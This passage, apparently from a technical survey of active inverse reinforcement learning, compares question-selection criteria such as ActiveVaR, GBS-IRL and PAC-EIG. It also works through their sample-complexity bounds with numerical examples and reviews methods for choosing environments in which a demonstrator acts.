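| Reduction in expected regret | 1 | 9.5 |
| 0.9-VaR of the immediate regret | 4 | 20 |

ActiveVaR therefore picks the question that reduces expected regret by 1 instead of the one that reduces it by 9.5. Expected myopic gain picks the better question. To fix ActiveVaR, Bajgar and colleagues propose a version based on immediate regret, which counts only the loss from the action in the state itself. This version would also pick the better question.

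The mistake matters here only if the demonstrator has time for just one question, because both methods would have settled everything after two. Once the learner knows the right action in the first state, the 0.9-VaR there falls to 18 and the learner asks its next question in the second state. If $\alpha$ were instead 0.75 or just below, the quantile in the first state would leave out the case with two mistakes, and ActiveVaR would ask in the second state first.

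The text of the ActiveVaR paper suggests that the learner can ask only in starting states, which could cause a worse failure. If the task always starts in the first state, the learner would ask for the same action again and again. Its 0.9-VaR would never fall below 18, because the remaining risk comes from a choice it can't ask about. To lower that risk, it would need to ask for a whole trajectory or ask in later states.

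Bajgar and colleagues call their example a "possible conceptual objection" and still consider ActiveVaR a strong option, which they say their experiments confirm.

### What a quantile ignores and what a mean ignores

A quantile is unaffected by how bad the worst outcomes are if they are improbable enough. A mean includes every outcome, but an unlikely large loss can affect it as much as a likely small one. The next table compares four places where the apprentice must choose between two actions, with $\beta = 2$. The last place is new. There the apprentice is 96% sure which action is right, but a mistake would lose 100.

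| Where the learner could ask | Chance of a mistake | Loss if mistaken | Expected myopic gain | 0.90-VaR | 0.95-VaR | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original fork | 50% | 1 | 0.381 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fork after one "left" | 12% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The high-stakes fork | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The rare disaster | 4% | 100 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With expected myopic gain, the learner asks about the rare disaster, and with 0.95-VaR it asks at the high-stakes fork. With 0.90-VaR, both of those score zero, and the learner asks at an ordinary fork where it can lose at most 1. The high-stakes fork has a 10% chance of a mistake, the largest chance that still gives a 0.90-VaR of zero.

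The stopping rule also misses the rare disaster. If that were the only risk left, a learner using the 0.95-VaR would stop at any threshold, despite a 4% chance of losing 100. It would still meet the user's requirement, since it is more than 95% sure of losing nothing. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.99 would make the learner ask about the disaster, but it would need more samples.

A learner that chooses questions by mean loss can skip one that a cautious user would want answered. Suppose the apprentice can ask about either the high-stakes fork, where its expected loss is 1.0, or a place where it has an even chance of losing 3, which gives an expected loss of 1.5. It would ask about the second place if it used the mean, but about the fork if it used the 0.95-VaR, because the loss there could be 10.

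The last column of the table is the conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the rare disaster, four of those five percentage points carry a loss of 100 and the fifth carries none, so the average is 80. This measure reflects the size of an improbable loss without averaging it with all the harmless cases. Brown and Niekum mention it as a possible replacement for the quantile in their bound but didn't test it.

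## How many questions are enough: bounds and what they assume

ActiveVaR includes a rule for when a learner should stop asking questions, but Brown and colleagues don't prove that the learner will reach that point or say how many questions it would need. Proving this requires assumptions about the demonstrator's mistakes, the range of possible rewards and what the learner can observe. Depending on these assumptions, the bounds run from under a hundred questions to trillions.

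### Generalised binary search

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite list of candidate rewards, each with one best action in every state. Each candidate has a weight, which is at first its prior probability. One round of their algorithm, GBS-IRL, works as follows:

1. For each state and action, add up the weights of the candidates that recommend that action.
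2. Ask in the state where the most popular action has the smallest share of the weight.
3. Multiply the weight of every candidate that recommended the demonstrator's action by $\hat p_+$, and the weight of every other candidate by $\hat p_-$.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

With two actions, step 2 picks the state that splits the weight most evenly, as in bisection, with one exception. Two groups of states are 1-neighbours if exactly one candidate recommends different actions in them. If the learner is fairly confident about two such groups but predicts a different action in each, it picks one of them at random and asks there. On the line with the parabola reward, these would be the points on either side of the gap where the learner thinks the peak lies, so the question tests its leading candidate.

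The demonstrator takes the best action with probability $p_+$ and each other action with probability $p_-$. This differs from the Boltzmann model, where a costly mistake is rarer than a cheap one. The learner uses its own estimates, $\hat p_+$ and $\hat p_-$, and the theorem requires $\hat p_-$ to be higher than the true error rate in every state. Melo and Lopes then prove that, after $t$ answers, the probability that the heaviest candidate is the wrong one is at most

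$$|\mathcal H|\,(1-\lambda)^t, \qquad \lambda = \kappa\,\min\Big\{\frac{1-c}{2},\,\frac14\Big\},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidates. The constant $c$ is close to 1 if some candidate recommends the same action almost everywhere, which makes questions less informative. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the noise:

$$\kappa = \min_s\,(\hat p_+ - \hat p_-)\left(\frac{p_+}{\hat p_+} - \frac{p_-}{\hat p_-}\right).$$

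To keep the probability of error below $\delta$, it is therefore enough to ask $\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$ questions.

Suppose there are two actions, the demonstrator is right 90% of the time, and the learner assumes 75%. Then $\kappa = 0.5 \times (1.2 - 0.4) = 0.4$, and $\lambda = 0.1$ if $c$ is at most 0.5. With 500 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, 93 questions are enough. With 5,000 candidates, the bound rises only to 116, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the 16 possible gaps on the line and a demonstrator who almost never errs, the bound is about 24 questions, six times the four that bisection needs.

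### When the bound fails

The theorem requires a chain of 1-neighbours between any two groups of states. The line meets this condition because moving one point along it changes the recommendation of only one candidate. Most tasks with a rich set of rewards don't meet it. With 64 states and four actions there are $4^{64}$ policies, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and each is optimal for some non-trivial reward. If the list contains every policy and all are equally plausible, an answer in one state gives no information about any other. The learner then has to ask in every state, and Melo and Lopes accept that choosing the questions would barely reduce their number. They see this as a reason to restrict the rewards considered.

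Without the chain, the learner can still ask about the state where the weights are most evenly split, but the guaranteed rate then holds only while some state has an even enough split.

Ties cause a different problem, because if a candidate allows several best actions in a state, $c$ can easily reach 1, which makes $\lambda$ zero. Melo and Lopes therefore settle for finding one good action per state, and stop once candidates with enough of the weight agree on one in every state. Alternatively, the learner can ask whether a particular action is optimal, which turns the task into yes-or-no classification. Robert Nowak had already developed generalised binary search with guarantees for this kind of task in 2011.

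Near-ties between actions are just as damaging if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model. With $\beta = 2$ and two actions that differ in value by 0.01, the demonstrator picks the worse one 49.5% of the time. The learner has to assume an error rate between 49.5% and 50%, so $\kappa$ is at most about 0.00005. The formula takes the minimum over all states, so a single near-tie would raise the bound for 500 candidates from 93 questions to about 740,000, even though a wrong choice there loses only 0.01 in value.

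The rate also falls to zero if the learner knows the noise exactly, because both ratios in $\kappa$ are then 1. Melo and Lopes gave the learner the exact noise in their own experiments, so their theorem does not guarantee a positive rate for those experiments.

The fork shows why. Suppose left is better and $\beta = 2$. A learner that knows the noise starts with odds of 1 against the truth. After "left" the odds fall to 0.135, and after "right" they rise to 7.39. Their average is

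$$0.881 \times 0.135 + 0.119 \times 7.39 = 1,$$

so the average doesn't change, although the odds fall 88% of the time. The proof works with this average. If the learner instead assumes that the demonstrator errs 25% of the time, the odds become 1/3 or 3 and their average falls to 0.65. But both learners would settle on whichever direction the demonstrator chose more often, so they would be wrong equally often. The missing guarantee is a weakness of the proof and not of the learner.

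### Information about the apprentice's mistakes

GBS-IRL is designed to find the entire correct policy, but an apprentice may need only a policy that is nearly as good. Bajgar and colleagues aim for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their criterion, PAC-EIG, scores a question by how much information the answer is expected to give about the apprentice's mistakes.

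For each state $s$ and each alternative action $a$, the learner compares $a$ with the apprentice's choice:

$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*_r(s,a) - Q^*_r(s,\pi(s))\}.$$

It then sorts the result into three classes:

- "correct" if $R(s,a) = 0$
- "approximately correct" if $0 < R(s,a) < (1-\gamma)\varepsilon$
- "not correct" if $R(s,a) \ge (1-\gamma)\varepsilon$

PAC-EIG is the mutual information between the demonstration and the full set of labels. A state's label can be certain even if the reward is not. In the settled state, where the better action is ahead by either 0.5 or 1.5, the apprentice is correct in both cases and PAC-EIG is zero.

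An earlier idea, measuring information about the total regret, fails in an example from the same paper. An apprentice can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions, one worth +50 and the other −100, but it doesn't know which risky action is which. The safe action has the best average value, and its regret is certain to be 50. A question therefore provides no information about the regret, even though a better action certainly exists. Labelling each alternative separately fixes this, because the learner doesn't know which of the two risky actions is better.

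While learning, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. In this example, it would take one of the two unknown actions, with an average value of −25. The proof depends on this rule, but the rule would be a poor way to choose the final policy if some mistakes are very harmful.

PAC-EIG ignores how far a mistake exceeds the threshold. The next table uses the earlier examples with $\beta = 2$ and a threshold of 0.01, assuming that the apprentice regularly visits every place except the corner by the lava.

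| Where the learner could ask | Reward-EIG | PAC-EIG | Weighted PAC-EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, ahead by 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| The original fork | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| The high-stakes fork (10% chance of losing 10) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| The rare disaster (4% chance of losing 100) | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| The corner by the lava | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

PAC-EIG ranks the original fork first among the places the apprentice visits, although a mistake there causes a loss of only 1. This fits the PAC objective, which depends on the chance that the loss exceeds a limit, not on the average loss.

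The weighted version multiplies $R(s,a)$ by the apprentice's discounted number of visits to $s$ before assigning the label. A mistake in a state the apprentice never reaches then counts as correct, so the learner no longer asks about the corner.

Bajgar and colleagues keep the same threshold for the weighted version, so the labels imply less. The total regret is the sum of the weighted losses over all states, so with 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, each weighted loss could be just under $0.1\varepsilon$ while the total is close to $10\varepsilon$. A threshold of $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of states would rule this out, but the learner would have to resolve smaller differences.

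To estimate the score, the learner computes the labels for every sampled reward and groups the samples whose labels all match. It averages the demonstrator's action probabilities within each group and compares each group's average with the average over all samples. An 8×8 gridworld with five actions has 256 labels, so a few hundred samples could easily all have different patterns of labels. Each group would then contain one sample, and the estimate would equal Reward-EIG's. This may be one reason only the weighted version, which makes more of the patterns match, did better than Reward-EIG on the 10×10 gridworld.

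### Proving that the learner won't get stuck

The proof shows in four steps that a learner using PAC-EIG can always find an informative question as long as its apprentice fails the PAC condition.

1. **High regret means a bad choice somewhere.** The apprentice's discounted visits to all states add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if every immediate regret were below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, the total regret would be below $\varepsilon$. Any reward under which the regret is at least $\varepsilon$ therefore has a state where the apprentice's action loses at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$.

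2. **One state is likely enough to be bad.** If the apprentice fails the PAC condition, rewards with high regret have a combined probability of more than $\delta$. Each of them has a bad state, possibly a different one. With $|S|$ states to share this probability, at least one must be bad with probability $\delta/|S|$ or more.

3. **An answer there provides a minimum of information.** The apprentice's action in that state has at least a $1/|A|$ chance of being optimal, since it is the most likely of the $|A|$ actions. Some alternative also has a chance of at least $\delta/\big(|S|(|A|-1)\big)$ of being better by the threshold. If it is, a Boltzmann demonstrator picks it at least $\exp(\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon)$ times as often as the apprentice's action. If the apprentice is correct, the demonstrator picks it no more often. The two cases lead to different forecasts, and Pinsker's inequality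 turns this difference into a minimum expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}.$$

4. **The learner can't gain information for ever.** The labels for all possible apprentice policies number $|S||A|(|A|-1)$, with three values each, so their entropy is at most $\ln 3 \times |S||A|(|A|-1)$. Dividing this by the minimum gain limits the expected number of questions:

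$$\mathbb E[N] \le \frac{4\ln 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

The middle label separates the two cases in step 3. With only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", losses just below and just above the threshold would get different labels even though the demonstrator would behave almost the same way in both cases.

The learner must be able to ask the demonstrator what to do in the bad state. If it asks for trajectories, it can request one that starts there, and the later steps can only add information. A learner restricted to a few starting states is not guaranteed a demonstration in the bad state.

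### The size of the bound

With 64 states, four actions, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the minimum gain is $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ nats per question and the initial entropy is at most 844 nats. The bound is therefore about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ questions, which would take more than 75,000 years at one question per second. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Bound on the expected number of questions |
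|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 128 states | $9.5 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Eight actions | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $9.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| $\delta = 0.05$ | $4.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| A demonstrator who never errs | $9.3 \times 10^{8}$ |

The last row shows how loose the bound is. If the demonstrator never errs, one answer in each of the 64 states reveals an optimal policy.

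Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. They emphasise that it is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and shows that learning continues. This guarantee of continued learning distinguishes PAC-EIG from action entropy, which can leave a learner asking questions in the jail forever. But the bound is too loose for planning how many questions to ask. On the 10×10 gridworld, it is about nine trillion questions, while the weighted criterion met the PAC condition by the fiftieth.

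A simple example shows how much of the bound reflects the difficulty of the problem and how much comes from a loose proof. Suppose there are 64 unrelated forks, each with two equally likely rewards that differ by 1, and $\beta = 2$. The task starts at a random fork and ends after one action. The learner must get every fork right with 90% probability, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/64$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

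Dividing the required reduction in entropy by the most information an answer can provide, instead of the least, also gives a lower limit on the number of questions. The initial uncertainty is $64 \times 0.693 = 44.4$ nats, and a learner that is 90% sure of the whole policy can have at most 4.8 nats left. No answer can provide more than 0.328 nats, so the learner needs at least 121 questions on average. About 284 are enough if it asks at each fork until the counts of left and right answers differ by four at 25 of the forks and by three at the rest. Even in the most favourable case, with $\gamma$ close to zero, the theorem gives about 1.5 billion.

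Part of the excess arises because the theorem allows for differences as small as 1/64, when every difference here is 1. With a difference of 1, the formula would still give about two million. Most of the remaining excess comes from step 2, which assumes that the learner never has a better question than one about a state with a very small chance of being bad, although early in learning the odds at every fork are even.

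Bajgar and colleagues suggest replacing $|S|$ with the number of states the apprentice can reach within $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is ten steps. Later visits still carry 35% of the discounted weight, so the proof would need a longer cut-off or different constants.

### What "probably" refers to

The probability in the PAC condition, like the 95% in the 0.95-VaR, is based on the learner's own belief about the reward. A learner that draws the wrong conclusions from the answers can therefore meet the condition with a bad policy.

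Suppose the demonstrator at the fork has $\beta = 0.5$ but the learner assumes $\beta = 5$. After a single answer, the learner is 99.3% sure which way is better and meets the stopping condition for $\delta = 0.1$. But this demonstrator goes the wrong way 38% of the time, so the learner will stop with the wrong policy equally often. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the learner knows $\beta$.

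A wrong prior can do the same. If the learner starts out 95% sure that left is better, it meets the condition without asking anything, and it will be wrong every time if right is better. The learner's probabilities match its success rate only on average over tasks whose rewards are drawn from the prior.

The 2013 bound instead limits how often the demonstrator's random errors lead the learner to the wrong candidate, whichever candidate is true. But it assumes that the true reward is on the list and that the learner doesn't underestimate the noise. Melo and Lopes always included the true reward among the 500 candidates in their simulations.

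Bajgar and colleagues describe PAC-EIG as the first active IRL method with a theoretical guarantee for noisy demonstrations, and write that all earlier work on sample complexity assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator. This claim is too broad, because the theorem in the 2013 paper, which they don't cite, allows for noise. It does seem true that theirs is the first bound of this kind on regret with a Boltzmann demonstrator, and that it needs neither a finite list of rewards nor a chain of neighbours.

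### Optimal demonstrators and unknown transitions

Other bounds assume that the demonstrator never errs but that the learner doesn't know how the environment works. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an agent choosing among paths to different objects. A person who recommends the path to a carrot may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but know that it is very hard to reach. The agent can't interpret the recommendation until it has learned about the paths.

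These methods use no prior over rewards. They estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. For a task with a fixed number of steps $H$ and no discounting, a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1[a \text{ is never chosen}],$$

where $h$ is the time step, $V_h$ can be any function of the state, and $A_h$ is zero or positive. (The published formula has a plus sign before the sum, but the definition of the Q-value requires a minus.) The terms in $V$ are the familiar potential shaping, and the last term makes unchosen actions worse by any amount. Both versions of the courier's reward would belong to the set for an optimal courier.

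The accuracy requirement has two parts. For every feasible reward, the estimated set must contain a reward whose optimal policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ under that feasible reward, which ensures that the learner hasn't missed the true reward. Every reward in the estimated set must also be close in this sense to some feasible one. Otherwise the learner could satisfy the requirement by including every possible reward.

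An error in the estimated reward can come from the demonstrator's policy or from the transitions. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and two co-authors separated these contributions for a learner with a generative model, meaning that it can try any action in any state without having to travel there. Lindner and colleagues adapted the analysis to tasks with a fixed length. They show that sampling every state, action and time step equally often needs at most on the order of

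$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2 |S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out logarithmic factors, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Each sample consists of a transition and a demonstrator action. The 2021 result corresponds to $H^4$, and the extra factor arises because Lindner and colleagues let the reward change from one time step to the next.

The constants are large here too. For 64 states, four actions, ten steps, rewards of at most 1, an allowed loss of 1 and 90% confidence, the stopping rule would require roughly nine billion samples.

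The AceIRL algorithm doesn't need a generative model. It repeatedly finds where its reward estimate is most uncertain, computes a policy to reach the states where more data would help, and follows that policy for several episodes while observing transitions and the demonstrator's actions. It stops once its estimated error is below a quarter of the allowed loss. In the worst case, it needs about as many samples as an active learner that has a generative model. A second bound is lower when the best actions are clearly better than the rest.

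Choosing samples can't help much in the worst case. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound for estimating the feasible set of order

$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta + |S|\Big),$$

and show that uniform sampling matches it up to logarithmic factors. Their accuracy requirement isn't the one that Lindner and colleagues use, so the two formulas are not directly comparable.

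Such counts include the samples a learner needs to find out how the environment works. Active learners of the kind described so far already know the transitions, so many of these samples are unnecessary for them. The distinction is especially clear in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021), which proves that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as $n \ln n$ for $n$ states. The proof constructs many tasks that are hard to tell apart and uses Fano's inequality to bound how much data a learner needs to identify the right one.

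In all of these tasks the demonstrator takes the same action everywhere, and only the effects of the alternative action differ, so the demonstrator's choices provide no information about which task it is. The bound counts observed transitions, and a learner that already knew the transition probabilities would need no samples. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019), gives an upper bound of order $n^2\ln(nk)$ for $k$ actions. For a fixed number of actions, the two bounds therefore differ by a factor of about $n$.

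*Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that any method that reliably learns the feasible set must consult the demonstrator at least $|S|$ times, because the set depends on which actions the demonstrator would take in every state. The bound holds for both optimal and suboptimal demonstrators in the settings the paper considers. In a task with 64 states, the learner therefore needs at least 64 answers, however well it chooses its questions.

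This many questions are needed partly because the goal is to find the exact feasible set, which treats every reward outside it as equally wrong. *Reward Compatibility* instead measures how far each reward is from explaining the demonstrator's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the feasible-set approach to demonstrators who make mistakes. A Bayesian learner can sometimes avoid asking in every state because its prior links the states, as it did on the line with the parabola reward.

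## Choosing the environment in which the demonstrator acts

A learner that asks all its questions in one environment eventually runs out of useful ones. For the courier's original and shaped rewards, even the first question in that environment doesn't help the learner tell them apart. An unreliable road to the depot does, and the size of the effect depends on how often the road is open.

Suppose the learner can set the probability $q$ that the road is open. Delivering next door is still worth 1, $\beta$ is 2, and the two rewards start out equally likely. The drive is worth $1.8q$ under the original reward and still 1.8 under the shaped one.

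| Chance that the road is open | Courier drives, original reward | Courier drives, shaped reward | Information from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| 50% | 45% | 83% | 0.082 |
| 0% | 12% | 83% | 0.283 |

The road that never reaches the depot is the most informative. If the courier delivers next door when the road is closed, the probability the learner assigns to the original reward rises from 50% to 84%.

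The formula for expected information gain can score environments as well as states. Bajgar and colleagues wrote their 2024 version to cover changes in the transition probabilities, but their experiments varied only the starting state.

### Moving walls and changing tasks

Amin and Singh give an example in which someone in a gridworld always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a square $y$ on the way has a smaller reward. The learner can find out which by moving the walls. If $y is now four steps away and $x$ is eleven, and the person goes to $y$ and stays there, $y$ must be worth at least $\gamma^7$ times as much as $x$, or about a fifth as much if $\gamma = 0.8$.

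If the learner can set the transitions freely, it can recover the whole reward up to scale and an added constant. It first finds the best and worst states by having the demonstrator compare states two at a time. In every other state, it then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds by binary search. Each environment can test many states at once, so about 20 environments are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the range.

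Real learners can choose from only a restricted set of environments. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment where the demonstrator's least helpful answer would rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. They tested an approximation of the rule on 10×10 gridworlds where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 environments, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. An error of 0.97 could make a square worth 1 look almost worthless. With only one environment, the best result had an error above 5.

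Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into two parts. One part is unknown and stays the same across tasks, such as a driver's courtesy towards others. The other is known and specific to the task, such as a reward for parking. Their learner identifies the unknown part by changing the known one:

1. In every state, give the demonstrator one action that stays there and another that leads to a reference state with a reward of 0.
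2. Add a known task reward to each state.
3. If the demonstrator leaves a state, its total reward is at most 0. If the demonstrator stays, it is at least 0.
4. Halve the range of possible values for each state and choose the next task rewards accordingly.

If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to determine all of them to within 0.01, up to an added constant. The known task rewards fix the scale. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows what the demonstrator chooses in every state. With 100 states, seven tasks provide 693 yes-or-no answers.

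This procedure relies on an optimal demonstrator. Each halving brings the two options closer in value, so a Boltzmann demonstrator's last answers would be nearly random.

Amin and colleagues also study what happens when the learner can't choose its tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates the right one only if the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of plausible rewards and plans for the one at its centre. Every correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner then fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With $d$ unknown reward parameters, this limits the number of mistakes to

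$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

or 1,065 for ten parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Even then, the learner may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it also learns nothing more.

### Where the current estimate does worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment $T$ in which even the best apprentice policy has the highest expected regret:

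$$\arg\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{r \mid D}\big[V^*_{r,T} - V^{\pi}_{r,T}\big].$$

The courier's three roads have scores of 0, 0.05 and 0.4, so this rule also picks the closed road. If the highest score is zero, planning for the posterior mean reward is optimal in every available environment.

The first test of the rule used mazes with three goals worth 1 and lava squares worth −1, where the learner could move the obstacles. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator went only to the nearest goal. With mazes chosen by the rule, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. With random mazes, it missed some of the goals.

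Computing the posterior takes too much computation in larger tasks, so Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate a separate reward from each environment's demonstrations and treat the resulting list as the learner's belief. They tested this on a continuous maze and on simulated robots whose body and gravity they varied. They gave the learner 50 demonstrations in total, from up to ten of 20 environments, then evaluated the learned reward in ten others. The next table gives the results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

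| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments helped in most of these tasks, but the evidence for choosing them actively rather than at random is weaker. Random environments did slightly better in two of the four tasks, and no difference between the two methods exceeded 1.5 times its standard error. On Swimmer, copying the demonstrator's actions scored 130, so there was no need to learn a reward.

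The method is also slow because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Choosing five environments took half a day to a full day on one machine.

### Curvature instead of a posterior

Villin and colleagues replace the posterior with a single estimate and a confidence region around it. The reward is linear, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the features $\phi$ are known and the learner has to find the parameters $\theta$. Each task lasts $H$ steps, and rewards are not discounted.

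Their demonstrator differs slightly from the Boltzmann one. It maximises the reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random, and its Q-values include future bonuses. It still picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta Q)$, so $\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$.

Let $V^*_P(\theta)$ be the demonstrator's optimal value in environment $P$, including the bonus. Its slope gives the total features that the demonstrator expects to collect. Its curvature,

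$$\mathcal H_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta),$$

is a matrix that shows how fast those totals change when the reward changes. For a change in direction $v$, the curvature is $v^\top \mathcal H_P v$, which is zero for potential shaping.

At the fork, the curvature with respect to the difference between the two rewards is $\eta p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of going left. With $\eta = 2$, it is 0.5 if the actions are tied, 0.21 if one is better by 1, and 0.0001 if one is better by 5. For the courier, the curvature in the direction from the original reward to the shaped one is 0 if the road is open, about 0.40 if it is open half the time, and 0.68 if it is closed.

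To estimate $\theta$ after $k$ rounds, the learner minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[V^*_{P_i}(\theta) - \theta^\top\hat\phi_i\big],$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the average of the feature totals in round $i$. At the minimum, the predicted totals match the demonstrated ones. Each term leaves out the directions in which its environment has no curvature, since otherwise random variation in the demonstrations could push the estimate along them.

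Adding up the curvature from every round gives the accumulated information $\mathcal H_{1:k}$. Once this is high enough in every direction that the available environments can reveal, the true parameters $\theta^*$ lie, with high probability, in the ellipsoid

$$(\theta_k - \theta^*)^\top \mathcal H_{1:k}\,(\theta_k - \theta^*) \le C_k.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow where much information has accumulated and wide where little has. The radius $C_k$ shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations per round, apart from a logarithmic factor. The probability here is over the randomness of the demonstrations and, unlike the one in the PAC condition, doesn't depend on a prior.

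The score of an environment is its information gain,

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal H_P\, v}{v^\top \mathcal H_{1:k}\, v},$$

with the maximum over the same directions. This is the score that limits the apprentice's loss in each environment: the loss in $P$ is at most about $g_k(P)\,C_k$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Warm up by going through the environments in turn and collecting demonstrations in each.
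2. Estimate the reward parameters.
3. Compute every environment's curvature at the current estimate.
4. Ask for demonstrations in the environment with the highest information gain.
5. Update the estimate and go back to step 3.

Suppose the courier has given ten demonstrations with the road open half the time, so the accumulated curvature towards the shaped reward is 4.0. In this direction, the gain is 0.17 with the road closed, 0.10 with it open half the time and 0 with it always open, so the learner would close the road.

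Choosing an environment takes little extra computation because the learner already has the policies from estimating the reward. With 100 environments, the rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues use would require training on the order of 2,000 policies to choose an environment in round 20.

### What the theorem guarantees

After the warm-up, the highest information gain falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of further rounds. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss in every available environment is at most on the order of

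$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward dimensions that the environments can reveal between them, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also accounts for noise from random transitions. Doubling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound. The result requires that the warm-up takes up at most half the rounds and that $m$ is not too large.

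The number of environments affects only the length of the active learner's warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the environments, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of $d_U$. If only one environment in 100 is informative, 99% of that learner's demonstrations come from uninformative ones. But the active learner's bound is lower only if there are more environments than reward dimensions.

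In an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. That term depends on how strongly behaviour there responds to reward changes that none of the available environments can reveal. A learner that had seen the courier only on open roads couldn't predict how the courier would act on a closed one, however many demonstrations it saw.

The learner can also choose all the environments in advance, by computing the curvature as if every reward were zero. This helps when the demonstrator is available only once. The bound still falls as $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, but its constant grows exponentially with the square of the task's length, so the bound is of little use for long tasks.

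These proofs assume that the learner knows $\eta$, though an appendix extends them to a wrong value.

### Ten environments, then a hundred mazes

Villin and colleagues first generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. They controlled how much the environments in a set differed in which parts of the reward each left undetermined. The learner saw one demonstration per round, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

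When all ten environments revealed the same information, active selection had no advantage, and even copying the demonstrator worked about as well. As the environments became more diverse, learners that received demonstrations in only one of them stopped improving. The next table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly diverse" sets, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets, some environments were similar to others and some were very different from the rest.

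| How the learner chose environments | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Highest information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Highest information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Highest expected regret (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| In turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The standard errors are at most 0.22, so the differences in the last column are clear. In the evenly diverse sets, the active learner chose each environment about equally often, so taking them in turn was almost as good. In the unevenly diverse sets, it concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and on the most isolated one.

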